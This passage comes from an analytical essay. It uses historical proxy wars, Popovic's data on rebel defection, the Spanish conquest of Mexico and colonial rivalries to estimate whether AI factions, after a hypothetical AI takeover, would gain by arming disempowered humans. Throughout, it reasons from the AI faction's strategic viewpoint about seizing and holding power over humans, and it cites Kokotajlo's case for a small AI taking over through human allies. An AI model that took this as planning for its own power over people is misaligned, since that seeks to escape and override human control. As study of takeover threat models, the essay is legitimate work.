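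The Taliban grew out of this war and took Kabul in September 1996. Bin Laden had returned that May, weak and short of money after Sudan pushed him out. Under Taliban protection he could train recruits, import weapons and move freely. Coll argues that the coalition the United States put into government after 2001, which included Massoud's organisation and Pashtun royalists, had been available to sponsor as an alternative ten years earlier.

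The blowback argument focuses on the decision to arm a proxy, but if Coll is right, some of the harm came from the sponsor losing interest after its victory. An AI faction that armed humans might therefore reduce the danger by helping to settle those humans' quarrels afterwards, though using them would then take more effort and resources.

### Pakistan as a sponsor

The United States could walk away from Afghanistan, but Pakistan shares a border of about 2,600 kilometres with it. Pakistan's generals wanted a friendly government there so they would face fewer enemies in a war with India. Pakistan also had huge numbers of Afghan refugees, many of whose sons had attended religious schools and had few prospects. The 9/11 Commission writes that Pakistan's rulers thought these young men might cause trouble at home but might be useful abroad.

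In early 1995 Pakistan's prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, reluctantly gave the ISI a free hand to build up the Taliban. For two years she told American officials that Pakistan had nothing to do with the Taliban. Pakistani intelligence officers reportedly also introduced bin Laden to Taliban leaders, apparently hoping to use his camps to train fighters for Kashmir, which Pakistan disputes with India.

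For a while this worked for Pakistan. Coll estimates that by the late 1990s a few thousand Islamist guerrillas were tying down about a dozen Indian divisions in Kashmir. A Pakistani general would have been hard to persuade then that supporting such fighters did more harm than good.

Pakistan's support for the Taliban began to backfire after 2001. The country officially supported the American war on the Taliban, while parts of its intelligence service kept their old ties to the group. Its army also moved against militants in the border region, where many local fighters had sheltered the Afghan Taliban or fought beside them. The government signed a truce with the militants in North Waziristan in September 2006, but it collapsed in July 2007, around the time of the army's siege of a radical mosque in Islamabad. In December 2007, several militant groups formed the Pakistani Taliban, or TTP, which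 went on to kill thousands of Pakistanis, including more than 130 children at a school in Peshawar in 2014.

Violence by the Pakistani Taliban (TTP) was blowback from Pakistan's support for the Afghan Taliban and other militants, but the group was never simply Pakistan's proxy. Only the members who had worked with the ISI, Pakistan's intelligence agency, were turning on a sponsor.

The Afghan Taliban are a clearer case. They regained power in August 2021 and no longer needed Pakistan to shelter them. Since then, Pakistan has accused them of sheltering the TTP, which they deny. In October 2025 the two countries fought for ten days before Qatar helped arrange a ceasefire. On 21 February 2026 Pakistan bombed what it called militant camps in Afghanistan. Within a week, the Taliban had attacked Pakistani border posts and Pakistan's defence minister had declared "open war".

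Two holiday truces brought only short pauses. Nearly three months of relative calm ended on 21 September with more air strikes, according to Reuters' *Pakistan says it killed 28 militants, Taliban reports three civilian deaths* (2026). The two governments rarely agree on whom the strikes have killed, as that headline suggests. On 17 October troops exchanged fire for hours along the border in the Kurram district, as Ahmed reported in *Pakistani forces, Afghan Taliban exchange fire after militants attempt to infiltrate Pakistan* (2026). They clashed there again in early November, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan destroys Afghan Taliban posts, foils Kurram infiltration attempt* (2026), a Pakistani account. The war was still going on in early December.

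Ahmed cites a United Nations count of more than 1,100 civilians killed or injured in Afghanistan by cross-border violence in 2026, as of September. Pakistani authorities said in October that militant attacks had killed 3,000 people in Pakistan since January. Many of those deaths occurred in Balochistan, which has its own separatist insurgency, so not all of them resulted from Pakistan's backing of the Taliban.

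Pakistan began the bombing in February, so the Taliban can say they were defending themselves. As in Jordan in 1970, the sponsor used force first. An AI faction could end up in a similar war without any human deciding to betray it, if the humans it had armed sheltered its enemies or were unable to expel them.

### Was it worth it to the sponsor?

The worst harm to the United States, the attacks of September 2001, came nearly 22 years after the first American weapons and more than 12 years after the Soviet withdrawal. Pakistan's open war with the Taliban came about 30 years after it gave the ISI a free hand. On Alexander's timescale of three or four years, a faction might have little reason to fear harm that took this long. But factions could go through far more change in one year than states do in ten, so human history may be a poor guide to how quickly a proxy would turn.

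Afghans suffered the most. The Diplomat gives the usual estimates, that the Soviet war killed at least a million civilians, 90,000 rebels, 18,000 Afghan government soldiers and 14,500 Soviet soldiers. The Soviet army and its Afghan allies did much of the killing, and there would have been a war without the CIA, but American policy at first was to keep the fighting going without giving the rebels enough to win. People considering an offer of weapons from an AI faction should probably give more weight to these figures than to what happened to the sponsor.

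Many of the Americans responsible were pleased with the result. The National Security Archive describes how the CIA's director toasted the Soviet withdrawal with his Afghan team while the rebels were still fighting. In January 1998, the French magazine Le Nouvel Observateur asked Brzezinski whether he regretted having helped future terrorists. In the published text, he replied by asking whether the Taliban mattered more to world history than the fall of the Soviet empire, and dismissed the problem as "some agitated Muslims".

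That text may be unreliable. Brzezinski later complained that the magazine had printed excerpts he never approved. The published version has him describing the aid of July 1979 as a way of drawing the Soviet Union into a trap, which Johnson accepts as fact. The declassified records make this unlikely, because they show that officials limited the rebels to $695,000 and non-lethal supplies for fear of provoking an invasion. The remark about agitated Muslims is more believable as a summary of his priorities, but he was judging the policy before most of the harm to Americans had happened, seven months before al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies and killed 224 people.

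He may also have overrated what it achieved. Many historians think the Soviet Union fell mainly because of Gorbachev and its own economy. If they are right, the Afghan rebels won the United States a valuable victory in Afghanistan but played only a small part in the Soviet collapse.

The attacks of 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and more than 2,400 American service members died in the war in Afghanistan that followed, but no Afghan rebel could have overthrown the American government. In the model of victory and betrayal, a sponsor that could lose so much less than it could win can accept a high risk of being attacked.

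An AI faction that lived among the humans it armed might not be so safe. Pakistan is a closer comparison, because the groups it once sponsored are just across the border and have allies inside the country. Pakistan has suffered far more for its size than the United States has, although its government and army have survived.

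## How often armed proxies turn on their sponsors

The Afghan war shows that arming a proxy can harm the sponsor, but one case cannot show how often this happens, and people remember this one partly because it went badly. A faction deciding whether to arm humans would want to know how often proxies turn on their sponsors and how much harm they cause when they do.

### Six other cases

The cases in the table are famous and ended in a range of ways, so they don't show how often proxies turn on their sponsors either. North Vietnam and Somalia were states, and their sponsors had less control over them than sponsors usually have over rebel groups.

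| Sponsor and proxy | What the sponsor gave | Proxy's strength next to the sponsor's | Was the shared enemy gone? | Who broke with whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam and the Khmer Rouge (1970s) | Training, weapons and, at first, Vietnamese troops | Much weaker | Yes, from April 1975 | The Khmer Rouge purged Vietnam's allies and raided Vietnam | Vietnam invaded and overthrew them |
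| China and Vietnam (1950–79) | Weapons, food, engineers and anti-aircraft troops | Weaker, but with a large and experienced army | Yes, from April 1975 | Vietnam sided with the Soviet Union; China attacked | A month of war in 1979, then Chinese withdrawal |
| Soviet Union and Somalia (1960s–1977) | Tanks, aircraft and advisers | Far weaker | No; Somalia's enemy, Ethiopia, became a Soviet client | The Soviet Union backed Ethiopia; Somalia expelled its Soviet advisers | Somalia lost its war with Ethiopia |
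| United States and the Hmong of Laos (1961–75) | Weapons, pay, food and air support | Far weaker | No; the enemy won | The United States left | Communist rule and mass flight |
| United States and the Iraqi Kurds (1972–75) | Weapons and money, alongside much larger Iranian aid | Far weaker | No; Iran made a deal with it | Iran and the United States cut off aid | The revolt collapsed within weeks |
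| Rwanda and Uganda with Laurent Kabila (1996–98) | Troops, officers and weapons | Weak as a rebel, stronger as ruler of a huge country | Partly; President Mobutu fell, but Rwandan militias survived | Kabila sent the Rwandan troops home | His sponsors started a second war |

Only the Khmer Rouge started a war against their sponsor. In two other cases the sponsors attacked their former proxies, when China invaded Vietnam and when Rwanda and Uganda attacked Kabila. All three wars began within four years of the partners defeating the government they were both fighting. In the other three cases the shared enemy survived, and sponsor and proxy never fought each other directly, although Soviet advisers helped Ethiopia defeat Somalia, which the Soviet Union had sponsored.

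This fits the argument that victory removes the common enemy that held a sponsor and its proxy together. But victory also left each of the three proxies in charge of a whole country, so these cases don't show how much of the effect came from losing an enemy and how much from gaining a state. An AI faction might separate the two by using human soldiers to win and then keeping the captured territory for itself.

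Vietnamese communists began training Cambodian recruits in Hanoi in the 1950s. After General Lon Nol seized power in Cambodia in 1970 and sided with the United States, Vietnamese troops did much of the fighting against him while the Khmer Rouge built up their own army. The Khmer Rouge leaders suspected Vietnam of wanting to dominate their country, and before the war was over they began killing comrades who had returned from Hanoi. Within weeks of taking the capital in April 1975 they were fighting Vietnam over islands, and in 1977 and 1978 they raided border villages and killed thousands of civilians. Vietnam, which had several times Cambodia's population and one of the most experienced armies in the world, invaded in December 1978 and took the capital two weeks later. China and Thailand then supplied what was left of the Khmer Rouge, so Vietnam spent another decade fighting its former proxy.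 Being much stronger than its proxy might therefore not protect a sponsor, since the Khmer Rouge attacked anyway and found new sponsors after they lost.

Kabila broke with Rwanda more because of his position than because of any old hatred. The forces that had carried out the Rwandan genocide of 1994 fled into Zaire, as the Congo was then called, and used refugee camps there as bases. According to *Helping Congo Help Itself*, Rwanda took the lead in creating a Congolese rebellion to break up the camps and eventually topple Mobutu, with support from Uganda and four other countries. Kabila led the rebels into the capital in May 1997. Many Congolese saw him as a foreign puppet because a Rwandan officer ran his army, and in July 1998 he told the Rwandan troops to leave. Rwanda and Uganda started a new rebellion within days. Angola, which had helped to install Kabila, joined Zimbabwe and Namibia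 in saving him, and the country split into at least five parts, each controlled by an armed group with a foreign backer.

### Counting the breaks

*Fragile Proxies*, a doctoral thesis by Popovic (2014), is the best attempt to measure how often armed proxies turn on their sponsors. It covers 188 pairs of a state and a rebel group that the state supported for at least two years between 1968 and 2012. Popovic excluded cases in which the support was only alleged, then searched news archives, leaked diplomatic cables and histories for signs that the rebels had acted against their sponsor's interests while still receiving its support.

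He calls all such acts defection and divides them into two kinds. In mild defection, the rebels disobey but the relationship survives. They might refuse to carry out an operation or reject a ceasefire the sponsor wants. In severe defection, they end the relationship by making peace without the sponsor's approval, giving up the fight, joining the enemy, or attacking the sponsor's soldiers or citizens.

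Of the 188 pairs, 81 (43%) had at least one defection. Fifty had a mild one and 41 a severe one, so ten must have had both. In an average year, about 8% of the pairs had a defection.

The 43% figure includes cases that don't amount to treachery. Popovic counts TELO, a Tamil group that India supported in Sri Lanka, as having deserted India in 1986. A rival group had just killed TELO's leader and more than 150 of its fighters, and most of the survivors went home. He also counts a complaint from Renamo, a rebel group in Mozambique, after its sponsor, South Africa, signed a non-aggression pact with Mozambique's government. Elsewhere in the thesis, he lists Renamo as a proxy that stayed loyal.

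Attacks on the sponsor were much rarer. Popovic gives no total, but his appendix labels nine entries as assaults, and these involve about ten pairs, or 5% of the sample. Half of those pairs consist of a Palestinian group and either Jordan, Lebanon or Syria, and two more consist of Libya and rebels from Chad. With so few cases, in so few places, the rate could easily have been half or double that.

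In most of these cases the sponsor had already made a hostile move of its own:

- Lebanon's army attacked refugee camps before Fatah, the largest Palestinian group, fired rockets at Lebanese airbases in the early 1970s.
- Libya occupied a strip of Chad in 1975. The next year, Chadian rebels whom it had supported attacked a Libyan party that was trying to raise a flag there.
- Libya arrested another Chadian leader in 1986, and its air force later attacked his men. They shot down a plane and captured 135 Libyan soldiers, whom they wanted to exchange for him.
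- Venezuela had begun detaining members of the FARC, a Colombian rebel group, before FARC fighters ambushed its border guards in 2004.

Popovic argues that breaks between rebels and their sponsors often begin when outside pressure leads a sponsor to change its policy and the rebels see the change as a threat to their gains or survival. An AI faction worried about blowback would therefore have to consider its own future conduct as well as the character of the humans it armed. If it expected to stop supporting them later, it should expect a higher risk that they would turn on it.

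The count has a serious gap for anyone interested in what happens after a victory. Popovic left out rebels who turned on their sponsor after the war or the sponsorship had ended, because he regards such a break as a matter between two governments. He gives Kabila and the Khmer Rouge as examples. The count also omits Hekmatyar's war on American troops, because American support for him ended in 1991, and India's war with the Tamil Tigers, because Indian support ends in 1986 in the data, a year before the fighting began. These are some of the best-known cases of proxies turning on their sponsors.

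### Which proxies break away

Popovic's main finding is that loosely organised groups defect more often. A sponsor gives orders and supplies to a group's leaders, who pass both on to commanders and then to local units. If the leaders control the supplies, they can punish a commander who disobeys. But a commander with his own local followers and income can ignore the leaders, and the sponsor has no other way to reach him.

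With other conditions at typical values, a group whose factions compete for the leadership has about a 21% chance of defecting in any year, compared with 9% for a decentralised group and 5% for a centralised one. If those risks stayed constant for five years, about 69% of the factional groups and 23% of the centralised ones would defect at least once. Popovic's 2017 article, also called *Fragile Proxies*, reports that the link between organisation and defection remains robust.

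Pakistan armed both Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammad to fight India in Kashmir. After Jaish gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India mobilised its army and the United States put pressure on Pakistan, which banned both groups and told them to lie low. Lashkar, which was tightly centralised, complied, but members of a Jaish faction joined two attempts to kill Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, in December 2003.

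Popovic tested several other explanations. Some of his results support arguments that political scientists have made about sponsors and armies:

- Rebels defected less when the government they were fighting had a larger army. McMahon and Slantchev's general also stays loyal when the outside enemy is strong.
- Groups that the sponsor had trained defected at a rate about 37% lower than others. Training may improve discipline, or sponsors may choose to train the groups they already trust.
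- Groups that shared an ethnic identity with the sponsor's leaders defected at more than twice the rate of others. Popovic had expected the opposite. He suggests that such rebels count on the sponsor's public to keep the support coming whatever they do.
- Having several sponsors made no clear difference, although Salehyan expected it to weaken control.

The last result is an average, and competition between sponsors clearly mattered in the Congo. The leaders of the RCD, Rwanda's new rebel force of 1998, agreed on little except removing Kabila. Its nominal head, Ernest Wamba dia Wamba, called for talks with Kabila almost from the start. Rwanda helped push him out, and he went over to Uganda. When the rebels captured the town of Lisala in 1999, a Ugandan general told them to choose between returning to the Rwandans and helping Uganda build a new rebellion, and most chose Uganda. A second AI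 faction could make humans the same kind of offer.

These results suggest that an AI faction would want a human force with a single chain of command. Disempowered humans might not have one, in which case the faction would have to create it or let them create it. A centralised force would probably obey better during the war, but it might also be better able to act together against its sponsor afterwards. Popovic's data end too soon to show whether that happens.

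### When the proxy takes power

Studies of regime change cover part of what Popovic leaves out, because they follow what happens after a sponsor gets the government it wanted. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke identified 64 covert and six overt American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the book, reports her finding that covert attempts replaced the target government 39% of the time and overt ones 66%. Arming rebels was only one of the covert methods, which also included coups, assassination plots and election interference.

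If an AI faction armed humans inside its rival's territory, the closest precedents would be the operations O'Rourke calls offensive, which aimed to replace hostile governments and roll back Soviet influence. The first 18 of these all relied on supporting dissident groups, and all failed. The first success came in Afghanistan. This record gives a faction little reason for confidence that arming humans would work.

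O'Rourke also looked at relations over the following ten years. Governments that the United States had installed were no less likely to get into a military dispute with it than governments it had never tried to replace. Such disputes include threats and shows of force, so they are far more common than attacks. Disputes were considerably more likely when the United States had tried and failed to replace a government. In those cases, the blowback came from the enemy the United States had provoked rather than from the people it had supported. War on the Rocks (2019) quotes O'Rourke as finding that most of the covert operations did not stay covert and that many "sparked blowback in unanticipated ways".

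Comparing installed governments with ordinary countries may slightly understate the benefit to the sponsor. The United States usually tried to replace governments it was already on bad terms with, so successors that caused only as much trouble as an ordinary country could still have been an improvement.

In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), Alexander Downes explains why installed leaders so often disappoint the states that install them. An installed leader has to satisfy both the foreign patron and the people at home, and the two usually want different things. Downes calls this the problem of competing principals. As Responsible Statecraft's *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash* (2021) summarises it, a leader who serves the patron risks being overthrown by the population, but serving the population angers the patron. In one of Downes's cases, Kabila became unpopular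 because he kept Rwandan officers in charge of his army, and dismissing them started a war.

The same could happen to a human leader whom an AI faction put in charge of a city or region. Even a leader who was grateful to the faction might have to defy it to keep the support of the people they governed, especially if those people blamed AI systems for their disempowerment.

Downes's evidence covers about 120 imposed regime changes between 1816 and 2008. More than 40% of the states involved had a civil war within ten years, according to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*. The results were worst when the intervener replaced only the leader, and when the defeated army broke up and its soldiers formed an insurgency. The political scientist James Lee Ray criticises some of Downes's statistical controls. Controlling for something that regime change itself causes can hide part of the effect of regime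 change.

Downes and O'Rourke (2016), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, found that imposed regime change damages relations between the intervening state and its target more often than it improves them. In most cases it either failed to reduce the risk of military disputes between them or increased it. In a later article on American efforts to remove Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, they wrote that covert methods fail far more often than they succeed.

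This work shows that installing a friendly government brings less cooperation than sponsors tend to expect, but none of it shows how often these governments attack their sponsors.

### Whether the weapons helped

A sponsor can also lose because its proxy achieves nothing. While the United States was considering whether to arm rebels in Syria, the CIA reviewed its own history of arming insurgents. Just Security's *CIA Report*, a commentary on press reports from 2014, says the review found that these efforts had a minimal effect on how conflicts ended, and even less when no Americans supported the rebels on the ground. President Obama said he had asked the agency for cases that had worked out well, and that "they couldn't come up with much".

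The review is secret, so it is hard to know what counted as success. An operation meant only to wear down an enemy might look like a failure if the test was whether the rebels won. The CIA also had some reason to be pessimistic if it did not want the job in Syria.

The United States armed Syrian rebels until 2017. According to Small Wars Journal, some of the missiles and small arms reached the Islamic State, which the United States was fighting. Members of Jordan's intelligence service made millions by selling weapons on the black market. The rebels need not have turned on the United States for its weapons to reach an enemy, because the weapons could be diverted before the rebels received them.

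If rebels need direct support on the ground to be effective, as the CIA's finding suggests, an AI faction would have to send some of its own machines to fight beside the humans it armed for them to improve its chance of winning much. But the faction that most needed human help would have the fewest machines to send.

### Three rates

People who argue about blowback often use one figure for three different things:

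| What happens | Best available figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy defects in any way | 43% of pairs | Disobedience, desertion, collapse and attacks while the support lasts |
| The proxy attacks its sponsor | About 5% of pairs | Attacks while the support lasts, but none after it ends |
| The harm to the sponsor outweighs the gain | None | Nobody seems to have measured it |

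Popovic measured the first directly. The second comes from his case descriptions and is probably too low as a lifetime rate, because it leaves out everything that happened after a war. Measuring the third would require estimating how each war would have gone without the proxy and then setting a value on the difference. Historians cannot agree on this even for Afghanistan.

The case descriptions give a rough idea of how serious the attacks were. Jordan in 1970 is the only case in which the armed groups called for overthrowing the government that had supported them, and they lost. Jaish could have killed Pakistan's president, but it could not have taken over the country. Most of the other attacks were skirmishes or local battles that the sponsor could easily survive.

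The model of victory and betrayal uses the chance that humans turn on their sponsor after a victory, but Popovic's 5% covers only the period before it. For the faction that could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, arming humans was worthwhile up to a betrayal risk of about 28%. Even if proxies were five times as likely to attack after a victory as during the war, the risk would be about 27%, and arming them would still be slightly better than refusing. The faction that could raise its chance only from 50% to 51% should refuse even at a 5% risk, because its limit was about 3%.

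Both answers depend on the model's assumption that a sponsor loses 60% of the value of victory in a revolt. No sponsor lost nearly that much in any of the assaults in Popovic's appendix. But those sponsors were states, and most did not have to share their territory with the people they armed.

### Who gets armed, and who gets noticed

Sponsors look for groups they expect to control and avoid those they distrust, so the groups they arm are probably more reliable than the ones they don't. An AI faction that chose as carefully could hope to be betrayed about as often as these sponsors are, but one desperate enough to arm whichever humans were nearby should expect betrayal more often.

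Karlén, Rauta and colleagues (2021), in *Forum*, a collection of short essays on the subject, report that the weakest rebel groups are less likely to get support because sponsors doubt that they will survive. The strongest groups often go without a sponsor because they would rather raise their own money than accept a sponsor's conditions. Most of the evidence therefore comes from moderately strong groups. Disempowered humans would start out weaker than almost any rebel group that has found a sponsor, and if a faction gave them very powerful weapons, they might end up stronger than most. The historical rates are therefore weak evidence of how often humans would turn on their sponsor in either case.

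Another problem is that most proxies lose, and a defeated group has little chance to turn on its sponsor. Suppose 20 out of 100 proxies win their wars, and five of those 20 later attack their sponsors. The rate is 5% for all proxies but 25% for the winners. A faction worried about what humans would do after a victory should use the 25%, because the overall rate understates that risk.

Secrecy hides both successful arrangements and betrayals. If a sponsor quietly arms a group, gets what it wants and ends the arrangement on good terms, neither party has much reason to tell anyone, whereas a betrayal tends to produce public accusations and sometimes a war. This makes betrayals look more common than they are. But a sponsor may also keep quiet about a proxy that took the money and ignored its orders, and Popovic warns that he found only a fraction of the defections that intelligence files must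 contain. It is unclear which effect is larger for disobedience. Attacks are harder to hide, so missing defections probably affect the figure for attacks less.

States keep arming rebels, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems that the method usually works. O'Rourke's reviewers were puzzled that the United States kept using it when it usually failed. One of them, Ryan Grauer, considers whether the country was powerful enough to be indifferent to failure. An AI faction might judge the odds better than American presidents did, or care more about the outcome, so it might arm proxies less readily.

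### When the sponsor leaves first

Popovic counts only breaks by the rebels, so his figures cannot show whether sponsors or proxies desert each other more often. His appendix includes cases in which the sponsor deserted first. In 1982, for example, Syria agreed to a ceasefire with Israel and abandoned the Palestinian fighters in Beirut. Their leader, Yasser Arafat, then refused to adopt Syria's position on an American peace plan, and Popovic recorded this as defection by the Palestinians.

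The Hmong were one of the peoples the United States armed and then left. From 1961 the CIA supplied Hmong villagers in the mountains of Laos, under General Vang Pao, to fight Laotian communists and the North Vietnamese army. His force grew to more than 30,000 men and tied down a much larger enemy force, while few Americans died. It depended on American aircraft for bombing, transport and much of its food. The United States wound down its support after a ceasefire in 1973. When the communists took over in May 1975, American planes flew out Vang Pao and about 2,500 others. Tens of thousands more fled to Thailand, and many died on the way.

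The Hmong still had their rifles, but they could not hold out for long without American aircraft and food. Humans who relied on an AI sponsor for ammunition, repairs and information about the enemy could end up in the same position. Their dependence would make them safe to arm, but it would also leave them helpless if the sponsor stopped supporting them.

Iran and the United States abandoned the Iraqi Kurds they had sponsored after Iran reached an agreement with Iraq. In 1972 President Nixon accepted a request from the shah of Iran to help the Kurdish leader Mustafa Barzani, who was fighting Iraq's government. Barzani distrusted the shah and relied on the United States to make sure he kept his word. A congressional committee under Otis Pike later found that both sponsors had wanted the revolt to weaken Iraq without ending in a Kurdish victory, which might have encouraged Iran's own Kurds.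 In March 1975 Iran settled a border dispute with Iraq and closed its frontier to Barzani's supplies. The United States also stopped its aid. Iraq attacked at once, and as many as 200,000 Kurds fled to Iran.

The agreement between Iran and Iraq is the kind of deal Ruthenis expects rival AI factions to make. The Kurds did not turn on anyone, and neither did most of the Hmong. If we counted only betrayals by proxies, both would look like cases where the sponsor kept control, even though both peoples ended their wars with less power than they had hoped for and many became refugees.

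The Kurds eventually set up their own government in northern Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, when the United States and its allies kept Iraqi aircraft out of the area. By then 16 years had passed, and the United States had fallen out with Iraq for reasons that had little to do with the Kurds.

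## When rival empires armed subject peoples

Cold War sponsors mostly wanted to weaken an enemy, and few hoped to rule the people they armed. AI factions after a takeover would already rule humans, or could expect to if they won. Colonial empires are a closer match in this respect, because they usually meant to govern the peoples whose help they wanted. Alexander drew on this history when he compared humans to Native Americans, and Ruthenis's tribe between two industrial nations is an invented example of it. The real cases below ended very differently, but like the famous proxy wars, they cannot show how often each outcome occurs.

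### Cortés and Tlaxcala

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. By August 1521 he had taken Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses this and two similar conquests to argue that a small AI could take over the world without overwhelming technology. The Spaniards had better weapons than the Aztecs, but not enough of an advantage to offset being outnumbered. Kokotajlo thinks they overcame this through experience and skill in diplomacy. The Spaniards knew which promises they could break, and each victory won them allies for the next battle.

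Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might therefore look more like humans fighting other humans who have AI advisers than humans fighting robots. The advisers might end up as the real rulers, using the people who obey them to suppress those who don't. He warned that he was not a historian. When readers objected that disease explained much of the outcome, he conceded the point, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories of the subject.

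In the comments on a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo put the native share of Cortés's army at 98%. He counts about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors in the final assault on Tenochtitlan, which would make the native share about 99%. The art historian Barbara Mundy, in an interview published by LAist, estimated that Cortés had about 20 native soldiers for every Spaniard when he first reached the city in 1519, which would be about 95%.

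Calling it Cortés's army may give him too much credit, since historians have pointed out that the local peoples were fighting wars of their own. The Publishers Weekly review of historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war between natives.

Tlaxcala, the Spaniards' most important ally, was a confederacy of four small states that had held out against the Aztecs for decades. Its army fought Cortés when he arrived. Hassig, in *Xicotencatl*, estimates that it killed almost a fifth of the Spaniards and thinks it was winning. Tlaxcala's rulers made peace anyway, because they had suffered heavy losses and had seen that Spanish guns, crossbows and cavalry could break up an infantry formation, which Tlaxcalans and Aztecs found very hard to do to each other. A few hundred Spaniards fighting beside a large Tlaxcalan army might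 therefore defeat the Aztecs.

Politics inside the confederacy also mattered. Maxixcatl, who ruled the state with the main market, favoured the alliance, while Xicotencatl the Younger, who commanded the army, opposed it. In October 1519 the Spaniards massacred the nobles of Cholula, a nearby city that had recently gone over to the Aztecs. Cortés's side blamed an Aztec plot, but Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans more likely steered him there, because the killings removed their enemies and restored Maxixcatl's influence in the city. Cortés later hanged Xicotencatl, officially for desertion. Hassig doubts that charge and notes that the hanging suited both Cortés and Xicotencatl's rivals at home.

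Cortés armed the Tlaxcalans only in a loose sense. They supplied their own weapons, food and tens of thousands of soldiers, and he added arms they could not make and men who knew how to use them. He also made them promises. After the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan in the summer of 1520, killing more than 865 Spaniards, the Tlaxcalans increased their demands to include lordship over neighbouring cities. They later said he had also promised them freedom from tribute. Guzmán Ortiz (2021), in *Informe de los méritos de la ciudad de Tlaxcala*, traces that claim through their petitions, where the promise first appears in 1562.

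If Cortés did make the promise, the Spaniards broke it almost at once. By 1522 Tlaxcala owed 8,000 fanegas of maize a year, several hundred tonnes. Its council had to collect the maize from its own commoners, which set the council and commoners against each other. The council was still asking the crown for an exemption in the 1680s.

The Tlaxcalans still did better than most of their neighbours. The crown never granted their labour and tribute to a Spanish settler, as it did those of many other towns, and Cliffipedia's entry on Tlaxcala lists the right to carry guns and ride horses among their privileges. Ocon's *La República de Los Indios* argues that their town council was largely the old native council under a Spanish name. They kept this autonomy by adopting Catholicism on their own terms and bargaining over each new demand. Other allies got less. *The Native Conquistador* (Brian, Benton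 and García Loaeza, 2015) describes a 1560 letter in which the rulers of Huexotzinco told the king that they had served him better than Tlaxcala had and deserved lower taxes.

In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo explains why the Spaniards' native allies misjudged what they were helping to build. In central Mexico, a dominant city taxed the others and mostly left their politics and religion alone, so the allies expected the Spaniards to do the same. Humans who helped an AI faction win could make a similar mistake if they assumed it would rule as human conquerors have.

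### Native nations between France and Britain

The Spaniards had no European rival in Mexico. In North America, France and Britain competed for more than a century, and native nations could play one against the other.

*The Middle Ground* (White, 1991) studies the Great Lakes region between 1650 and 1815. Many of the peoples there had arrived as refugees from wars with the Iroquois, and the French became their allies. White thinks the accommodation between them depended on three conditions: power was roughly balanced, each side needed something the other had, and neither could gather enough force to compel the other. Under these conditions, the French gave their allies presents, including guns and powder, and spent a lot of time settling quarrels among them.

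France had to court native nations more generously than Britain did because it had far fewer settlers. In the 1750s it had perhaps 70,000 in Canada, while the British colonies had well over a million. Native warriors made up most of the force that destroyed General Edward Braddock's British army in 1755. A faction short of robots might court humans for a similar reason.

White finds that the French had the most influence when they looked weakest, giving goods freely and mediating, and lost it when they used force. The historian Gilles Havard disagrees, arguing that the French dominated the region and used mediation to manipulate native peoples. White accepts that mediation was a form of power, but he argues that it largely followed native practices and that French officials found it slow, expensive and frustrating. A sponsor could be generous either because it had to be or because generosity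 gave it control, and its allies might not find out which until its circumstances changed.

In 1763, France lost the Seven Years' War and gave up Canada. Its native allies lost both a trading partner and a protector against Britain, according to Lumen Learning. The British commander, Jeffrey Amherst, had already decided that giving them gifts was a waste of money. Mount Vernon's *Pontiac's Rebellion* explains that gifts sealed political relationships in most native societies, so ending them amounted to ending the alliance.

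That May, nations from the Great Lakes to the Ohio Valley attacked the British. By the end of June they had taken every western fort except Niagara, Detroit and Fort Pitt. They hoped for French help that never came, and the war ended in a stalemate in 1765. Britain promised to respect native ideas of alliance and recognised the nations' autonomy. The nations kept some leverage after the French left, as White suggests by titling his chapter on the war *Pontiac and the restoration of the middle ground*. They could no longer threaten to join another empire, but they could still make British rule very expensive. Lumen Learning notes that native confederacies still controlled much of the land Britain claimed.

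After the American Revolution, native nations faced a new pair of rivals, Britain and the United States. Britain supplied them against the United States but would not fight for them when that meant a war it did not want. After American troops defeated a native confederacy at Fallen Timbers in 1794, the garrison of a nearby British fort shut its gates against the retreating warriors. In the peace talks of 1814, Britain demanded a separate native territory south of the Great Lakes, then dropped the demand.

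White dates the end of the middle ground to when native peoples could no longer force whites to bargain. By then the United States had more than seven million people. Rivalry between the powers had brought native nations several generations of better treatment, but it had not stopped one of those powers from outgrowing them.

### Saint-Domingue

The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, started with far less than the Tlaxcalans or the nations around the Great Lakes. They numbered around half a million, nearly nine-tenths of the population, and grew sugar and coffee. They had no recognised territory, army or government, and French law treated them as property. Of the peoples in these cases, their position was the most like that of humans disempowered by AI.

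The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue rose against the planters in August 1791, before any empire had offered to arm them. When France and Spain went to war in 1793, the Spanish governor of neighboring Santo Domingo recruited the rebel leaders, among them Toussaint Louverture. Spain gave them weapons, money, uniforms and military rank. It also offered freedom to those who fought but had no intention of ending slavery.

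France's two commissioners in the colony, Léger-Félicité Sonthonax and Étienne Polverel, had few loyal troops, and the planters hated them. In June 1793 the French governor led a revolt against them. They offered freedom to any slave who would fight for the French Republic, and with the help of bands of rebel slaves they drove the governor out. The offer did not win over the main rebel leaders, and a British invasion was likely. On 29 August Sonthonax declared everyone in the north of the colony free. Polverel soon did the same elsewhere, and in February 1794 the government in Paris abolished slavery throughout the French empire.

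In about ten weeks, the French went from offering freedom to soldiers to offering it to a whole population. The commissioners already sympathised with abolition, but they probably would not have moved so quickly if they had felt secure. This supports the argument that a losing faction has the strongest motive to empower humans. However, the commissioners were trying to win over people who had already organised and armed themselves. A faction might see much less reason to win over humans who had not.

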